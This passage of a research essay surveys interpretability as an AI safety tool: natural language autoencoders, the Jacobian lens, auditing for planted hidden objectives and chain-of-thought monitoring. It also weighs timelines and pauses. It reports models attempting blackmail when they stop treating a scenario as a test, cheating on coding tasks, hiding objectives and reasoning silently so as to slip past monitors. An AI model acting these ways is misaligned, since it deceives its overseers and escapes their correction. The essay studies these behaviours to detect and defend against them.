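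Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Two could use sparse autoencoders and quickly found latents related to reward-model bias. A third had the training data but no autoencoder, and succeeded by starting the model's answer with a fake private note, which the model then completed. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed. Access to more than conversation clearly helped, but the third team's success shows that an autoencoder was not essential.

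The invented documents also made the objective easier to find than one that emerged from thousands of unremarkable examples. In later work by Trenton Bricken and others, automated auditors succeeded with an autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents but failed with one trained on data without them, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a way of searching the training data.

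### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and her or his co-authors at Anthropic developed a tool that does not need those documents.

 A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the language model. One copy receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both copies to minimise the average of

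‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. This is the same idea as a sparse autoencoder, but with English text in place of a dictionary of latents. The NLAs that the team tested explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

The training does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the team first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude guessed what a model would be thinking about at that point. The two copies could still have developed a private code, but paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction.

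The team then repeated the auditing game with AI agents as auditors. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Without an NLA they succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. This improvement helps with suggesting hypotheses. If attempts were independent, 20 of them at 12% would give a 92% chance of at least one success, although someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones. The success rate is far too low for certification, since a single clean audit would be almost no evidence that a model had no hidden motivation. The choice of layer also mattered, as NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the specific biases but never mentioned reward models.

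NLAs also helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to the user as a native Russian speaker long before the model switched to Russian. This led the team to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language. The NLA did not have to be reliable here, because the team could check its suggestion against the training data.

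Many individual claims in the descriptions that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, but only 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about details. The paper also describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in which an NLA started from deliberately false summaries written by Claude. After training, 99.3% of this NLA's claims were implausible, yet it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an NLA that started from honest summaries. Even with the honest start, only 7.6% of claims were plausible, down from 21% before the main training.

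One likely reason is that the descriptions usually quote the last word of the text correctly, and this may be enough for a fairly good reconstruction. The experiment used a small model and little data, and Anthropic's NLAs are much more accurate. But the experiment shows, as work on sparse autoencoders did, that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

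Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They read descriptions at 50 random points in each answer and counted the answer as test-aware if any of them mentioned an evaluation. By this measure, the model was aware in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations.

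The researchers can't check these figures against what the model believed, but they could check whether the figures moved in the right direction. Making prompts more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations they tried. The exact percentages are less informative, because reading more points per answer would raise them. The method also misses cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, apparently because 50 points were too few for such long answers.

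### The Jacobian lens

Another Anthropic tool gave stronger evidence that test awareness changes behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap later used to translate neurons' outputs into words. The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later on. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change to the residual stream would affect the model's final layer at that token and all later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. The scores for an activation h are then

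scores = W × norm(Jh)

where norm rescales the result and W is the model's own table for turning its final vector into word scores. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and so assumes that every layer represents things in the same way.

The researchers applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where the model learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. As the model read the emails, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words like "fake" and "fictional" and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

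| Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario | Unchanged | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Said that it was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

By the rule of three, 180 trials without blackmail would suggest a blackmail rate below 1.7%. The rate was 7%, about four times that limit, once the model stopped treating the scenario as a test. The 7% is not a reliable estimate of what the model would do in reality, because removing directions can have side effects, and in most of the altered runs the model still refused on ethical grounds. But the experiment shows that a behavioural test can produce a reassuring result partly because the model recognises it as a test.

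### Could the lens serve as an alarm?

*Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* found that monitoring a small set of words with the J-Lens adds almost no compute to running a model, whereas an NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and become more broadly misaligned as a result. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake" and "secretly" ranked highly as the model began its answer, but they were almost absent in a version without the harmful training. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in the model from the auditing game, even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?"

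These results are promising, but 40 prompts are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. Even if none of the 40 caused a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 7%, and an alarm that flagged 7% of all conversations would be useless on its own. The lens showed no signal for the cheating model outside coding. It also works only with single words, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the representations it reads.

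The Jacobian lens may not work on every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tested it on two old, small models, where it did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested in one and in 22 of 23 in the other. Larger models may be different, but anyone who wanted to use the Jacobian lens as an alarm would have to validate it again for each new model.

A paraphrase can also defeat an alarm based on latents. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) give the example of a request about growing a pathogen. After a small change in wording, the strongest latents concerned workplace culture instead of bacterial culture. When a language model rephrased whole sentences, about 14 of the 20 strongest latents stayed the same in Gemma 2 2B, averaged over its layers, but only about 5 did in GPT-2. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, since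 replacing a single word changed GPT-2's prediction for 21% of sentences.

### From explanations to proofs

A mathematical proof would cover untested inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to turn explanations into proofs for 151 tiny transformers. Each had one attention head and no MLP layers, and its task was to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

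The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each step up in size. If the numbers are 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets just over half of the attention. Checking all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs gives the exact accuracy, but a language model has far too many possible inputs to check this way. Gross and colleagues used their explanation of the networks to shorten the proof of their accuracy. For example, they proved that if a network is right on certain simple inputs, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more complicated inputs made from the same numbers.

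The proofs assume the worst possible values for whatever the explanation leaves out. They are therefore valid even if the explanation is incomplete, but the accuracy they guarantee is lower.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
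| Simplify further, with cruder limits on the errors | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The last row shows the main obstacle to proofs about larger models. Small unexplained errors mostly cancel out, but a proof has to cover the case where they all add up. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. If each layer could double the error from the one before, the worst case after 50 layers would be about a quadrillion times the original error. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases. That might be enough for ordinary mistakes, but not for hidden triggers, which are designed to be atypical.

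Later work extended such proofs to modular addition and related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the difficulty of writing the proofs by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models. AI now produces many machine-checked proofs in mathematics, so it may soon remove that bottleneck, but writing proofs faster would not shrink the unexplained errors.

Others use automated tools that calculate the range of outputs a network can produce for a range of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses them to find circuits with guarantees, but the tools can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Ladner and Althoff used similar tools to calculate an upper bound on how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can be from the real activation. Special training reduced this bound by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. Even then, they could prove for only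 two or three of the 20 strongest latents that they would stay among the strongest when the wording changed. They also had to treat each layer separately, because the tools could not follow a set of inputs through the whole model.

A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. "Names the largest of four numbers" is easy to state, but nobody has an equally exact definition of "does not deceive its users".

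### Which puzzles stand in the way

The open puzzles affect the four uses very differently.

| Use | Polysemantic neurons | Dark matter | Branch specialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Explaining an incident | Makes it harder | Makes it harder | Little effect |
| Raising an alarm | Little effect | Makes it harder on unusual inputs | Little effect |
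| Certifying absence | Makes it harder | Blocks it for methods based on SAEs | Little effect |

A linear probe can be useful as an alarm for scheming whether or not its direction is a "real" feature. But researchers lack labelled examples of genuine scheming, so they have to use planted objectives and staged scenarios instead. Dark matter, the part of a model's computation that interpretability tools leave unexplained, matters more for unusual inputs, such as the scrambled prompt on which Anthropic could not trace a refusal.

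To explain an incident, researchers need to tell rival explanations apart more than they need to solve any of the three puzzles. This was easy for the Russian answers because the faulty training data showed which explanation was right. Without such evidence, researchers would have to rely on testing explanations with interventions, and several incompatible explanations can pass those tests.

An unexplained remainder is a problem for certification because it could contain the dangerous property. If Cammarata is right about neurons, this problem may be smaller than it looks, because a description in terms of neurons has no reconstruction error. Researchers would still have to show what thousands of neurons can do in combination, and by Hilton's estimate they understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Solving all three puzzles would therefore not be enough for certification.

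Branch specialization could still help indirectly. If developers knew how to concentrate a dangerous capability in one part of a model, they could delete that part, as Roland and colleagues did with their virology module. They would then have to show that the capability was gone. This is easier to test than the absence of a hidden goal, because testers can retrain the model and see how quickly the capability returns.

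## Whether interpretability can mature in time

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he found it basically unacceptable for humanity to be ignorant of how they work. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also bet strongly that between 2030 and 2035 interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", able to diagnose problems even in very advanced models.

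The forecast about AI has held up better than the goal for interpretability. AI has solved many well-known open problems in mathematics but still does badly at open-ended research, so "country of geniuses" describes it in some subjects but not others. In Anthropic's auditing game, one measure of interpretability, agents with a natural language autoencoder found a planted motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. On a generous reading of "by 2027", Anthropic has 13 months to go from that rate to reliably detecting most problems.

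Nobody can settle the longer bet before 2030. But Amodei bet on interpretability's "current trajectory", and his company's interpretability team has since changed direction.

### When the need arises

Forecasters disagree about when people will need to rely on interpretability, partly because they worry about different events.

| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, April 2025 | A "country of geniuses" | As soon as 2026 or 2027 |
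| Nanda's team, December 2025 | Human-level AI, in the early scenarios they prioritise | End of 2027 to end of 2030 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | High risk of an AI takeover | By November 2029 |
| Kapoor and colleagues, November 2026 | Large effects on society | No date; organisations set the pace |
| Amodei, April 2025 | A reliable "MRI for AI" | 2030 to 2035 |

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. If Christiano and Amodei are both right, the period of high risk will start before interpretability is ready for it, because the earliest date for Amodei's MRI is five months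 after Christiano's three years end.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that people and organisations change more slowly, and that this will determine when the effects arrive. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. On this view, a hospital or a court needs strong assurance only when it gives an AI system real authority, and it can wait to do so until the evidence is good enough.

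That argument is weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model for their own research without waiting for others to adopt it. According to *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), risks now emerge earlier, during AI development. Slow adoption elsewhere would not delay those risks.

Interpretability is already needed for some purposes. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Explaining such incidents is the second of the four uses of interpretability, and it can't wait until 2030. The forecasts matter more for certification,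 because nobody yet has a method for it that would work.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers use a second model to read it for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025) recommended investing in this monitoring but warned that it may be fragile. Neel Nanda, who signed the paper, told Wiblin it was "kind of wild" that the monitoring works at all.

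A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what influenced its answer. Nanda described models that answered yes both when asked whether magnesium has a higher atomic number than aluminium and when asked the reverse. Their written reasoning supported each answer with selected facts and never mentioned the influence of the question's order. But he thought complete honesty was too high a standard, because what matters for safety is whether a model could plan something like sabotage without any of the plan appearing in the text.

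The answer depends on how much a model can do in its head. If a plan is too complicated to work out without writing, the text will probably give it away. AISI therefore tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down any steps. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. (These times describe how hard the problems are for people, not how long the models took.)

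Mathematics problems are only a stand-in for plans that a model might hide. A model that can do 40 minutes of algebra silently may not be able to plan sabotage silently, and the test doesn't show that any model tried to. But models are clearly getting better at reasoning silently, and developers report this too. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

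In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI models with lower perplexity after initial training, meaning that they predict text better, were also better at reasoning without writing out their steps. Initial training is meant to improve text prediction, so developers can't remove this cause without giving up one of their main ways of improving models.

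Some changes in architecture had a similar effect. draganover (2026) writes in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. Such a model runs the same layers several times, so it can do more steps of computation between one written word and the next. draganover wants every leading lab to publish how its models' silent reasoning changes with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. A 2025 paper made a similar request, asking developers to report changes of this kind. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote that paper.

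Models could also write their reasoning down but leave out the incriminating parts. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were poor at this, and called the result reassuring. By November, Wang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both improve this ability. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

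AISI concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The abstract of the full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

When models wrote down most of their reasoning, tools that read activations were a useful extra check. As models write down less of it, these tools may soon have to detect problems that appear nowhere in the text. That requires an alarm, which we don't yet have. Fortunately, building one depends less on solving the long-unsolved puzzles than certifying a model does, though someone has to validate the alarm for each new model.

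### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand models completely. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced its change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team wrote that it was disappointed by the progress of such ambitious work, including its own. Models had also become capable enough to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as cheating on tasks and recognising tests. Most existing techniques worked poorly on that behaviour because it occurs in large models that carry out long tasks and use other software.

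Their main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell unexpectedly to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team measured the difference in the model's activations between a prompt suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%.

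In a talk published as *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda concluded from this that near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to the result and that the simplest available method had worked. He contrasted it with the first half of 2024, when his own team worked on improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders, and he didn't think he had learned much from that work. The team now starts from a concrete goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested, and picks a task on current models to measure progress towards it. The team still welcomes exploratory work but aims to check after two weeks whether it has produced anything useful.

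In a companion post, Google DeepMind's researchers described a more modest alternative to proving that a model is aligned. If a model introduced a security hole into important monitoring code, investigators would gather evidence on whether it was scheming or merely confused. They could answer that question without ruling out deception elsewhere in the model, because it concerns a single event.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still calls the older aim of ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and says it might succeed with more time and investment. But Nanda and his colleagues want to judge it by what it achieves on practical tasks rather than by how small the reconstruction error is.

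*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability by whether it beats other methods on practical tasks. It argues that interpretability takes extra effort that methods which don't look inside the model avoid, so the projects that survive are the ones that beat those methods, whether or not anyone understands more than before. The objection has some force. Nobody needs a neural network to add two numbers, so the work on modular addition would have looked useless by this standard. But the history of sparse autoencoders shows that researchers can also spend years improving their scores on a measure of understanding that turns out to be a poor one.

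### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's team had been the best-known defender of the ambitious approach. According to Lindsey, it had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. On 3 December 2026, he announced that the team had substantially shifted its priorities over the previous year, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

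His reasons are mostly about present needs. As models write down less of their reasoning, someone has to develop monitors that read activations. When incidents happen, investigators have to be able to establish the cause and explain it to the public. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

Anthropic has kept a programme of basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training. The programme is broader than the old plan because it describes models at several levels of abstraction, including the level of small components. Anthropic also still supports work on the smallest components, such as Shone and Dunlap's study of neurons, which came from its fellowship programme.

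### Out of reach or too slow

These decisions could mean that full understanding is impossible, that it will come too late, or just that other work is more useful. DeepMind's reasons include all three.

Nanda and his colleagues list several obstacles that concern difficulty rather than time. Sparse autoencoders leave an error that "shows no signs of going away". Features may be in superposition across several layers. When researchers remove one part of a model, other parts compensate. Models also increasingly work through long chains of randomly sampled words and calls to other software, so explaining how a model picks one word covers very little of what it does.

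Cammarata's essay, published ten months later, weakens the first two obstacles, at least for neurons in MLP layers, but does much less about the other two. If a model writes 10,000 words while working on a task, changing one of them can change the words that follow, so researchers can't easily isolate what that word did. Google DeepMind's companion post nevertheless calls the study of such reasoning highly tractable and says the field has neglected it.

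Nanda's team gives extra weight to human-level AI arriving within two to five years, but argues in the same post that researchers should want quick feedback even if it is 20 years away. The team would probably have changed its methods even without a short deadline, which makes its decision weaker evidence about deadlines.

Anthropic's decision suggests that safety teams need help now, but it doesn't rule out achieving full understanding later. The decision came after Cammarata's essay, but most of the shift had happened before the essay, so the decision isn't a judgment of his results.

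The two decisions show that people with unusually good information don't expect full understanding soon enough to make it their main project. The decisions aren't independent, since both teams had spent years on sparse autoencoders and seen similar results. The prediction may also be partly self-fulfilling, because full understanding will take longer if the largest teams work on other things.

### The case that full understanding is close

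Cammarata thinks the outlook for interpretability is far better than he had feared. He describes two ways to study a network. Researchers can examine its neurons and circuits and run experiments on them, or they can start from a hypothetical list of features and design increasingly sophisticated methods to extract them. He believes the field took the second approach because it wrongly thought networks were tangled. If he is right, past progress was slow because of a mistake that researchers can now correct, so it is weak evidence of how fast they could progress.

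His most interesting argument for speed is that AI development might help interpretability, as newer architecture made InceptionV1's last layer easier to understand. Agents can also run huge numbers of experiments. If both trends continue, interpretability could speed up along with AI.

But legible neurons are only the beginning of an explanation, and not all design changes help. A looped transformer uses the same neurons several times for each word, and a neuron might do something different on each pass. testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the labs knows whether Goodfire's methods work on models with unpublished architectures, but thinks it reasonable to expect some of the work to carry over. It would be a strong result if Cammarata's team explained a complicated behaviour in a current commercial model and correctly predicted how the model would act in situations unlike those they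 had studied.

### The case for partial tools

Nanda thinks people will have to manage without full understanding, but can still benefit a great deal from interpretability. Summarising their interview, Wiblin writes that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision "probably dead". Nanda has gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would matter enormously to seeing a high chance that it will matter a moderate amount. Wiblin suggests that tools that pick up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time might be enough, as one of several layers of protection.

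Suppose a model represents a hidden plan on five separate occasions. If the tool can read the relevant concept and has an independent 90% chance of detecting the plan each time, it will miss all five only once in 100,000 cases. But if the concept is among the 10% that the tool can't read, it will miss the plan every time. Overall, the tool finds about 90% of such plans, and checking more often hardly helps, so the other layers have to find the rest.

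This is the most practical of the positions, because teams can start with the tools they have. But layers protect people much less if they fail together, and several are getting weaker as models become more capable. More capable models are better at recognising tests and at reasoning without writing it down, so behavioural tests and monitoring of written reasoning could both fail on the same model.

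### The case for slowing down

A third view is that interpretability can't provide enough assurance in time, so developers should slow down or rely on other evidence. The argument for slowing down is that a company can decide when to start a training run, but nobody can schedule the discovery of a new idea. At the historical rate, there is only about a 3% chance of solving all three open puzzles within three years.

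The obvious alternatives to interpretability are test results and written reasoning, but relying on them is harder to defend. AI control safeguards, such as limits on which systems an agent can reach, are more robust, but restricting an agent's access also makes it less useful.

Interpretability is still useful to people who want to slow AI down. Google DeepMind researchers argue that rigorous evidence about a warning incident would help people respond to it properly, even if it weren't enough by itself. Governments are more likely to agree to a costly pause if investigators can show that a model was scheming than if confusion would explain its behaviour equally well.

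### Buying time

In 2025, Amodei proposed export controls on computer chips as a way to gain time for interpretability. If the controls gave the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years over China, these countries could use part of that lead to get interpretability ready. Without such controls, he expected the two sides to reach powerful AI at the same time, and he thought that competition would then make any slowdown "essentially impossible".

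Nineteen months later, Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI capabilities research.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The figure comes from a model and depends on its assumptions, but a small number is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its announcement does not bind its competitors.

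The historical rate of solutions gives a rough idea of what different amounts of time are worth to interpretability.

| Extra time | Chance of solving at least one of the three open puzzles in that time |
|---|---|
| Two and a half days | 0.2% |
| Six weeks | 4% |
| One year | 30% |
| Two years | 51% |

Even two years would probably not be enough to solve all three, and certification would require further work even if they were solved. More time would help Nanda's approach more, because two years is enough to build and test several generations of alarms. Anthropic's delay brings negligible gains under either approach unless it persuades other companies to delay too.

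A longer delay would therefore need many companies, and probably several governments, to act together. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, also calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Each participant would want to know that the others were keeping to the agreement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how companies divide up their computing power. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators about as much access as its internal risk teams have. Such measurements don't require a conceptual breakthrough, though they wouldn't explain how any model works.

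A pause would also help some areas of interpretability research more than others. Researchers can study branch specialization in a network from 2014 and dark matter in models that anyone can download, so they could use all the extra time. But Anthropic could not study Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests until a model recognised them that well. Some problems will likewise appear only in future models, so researchers will have to study them after the pause ends.
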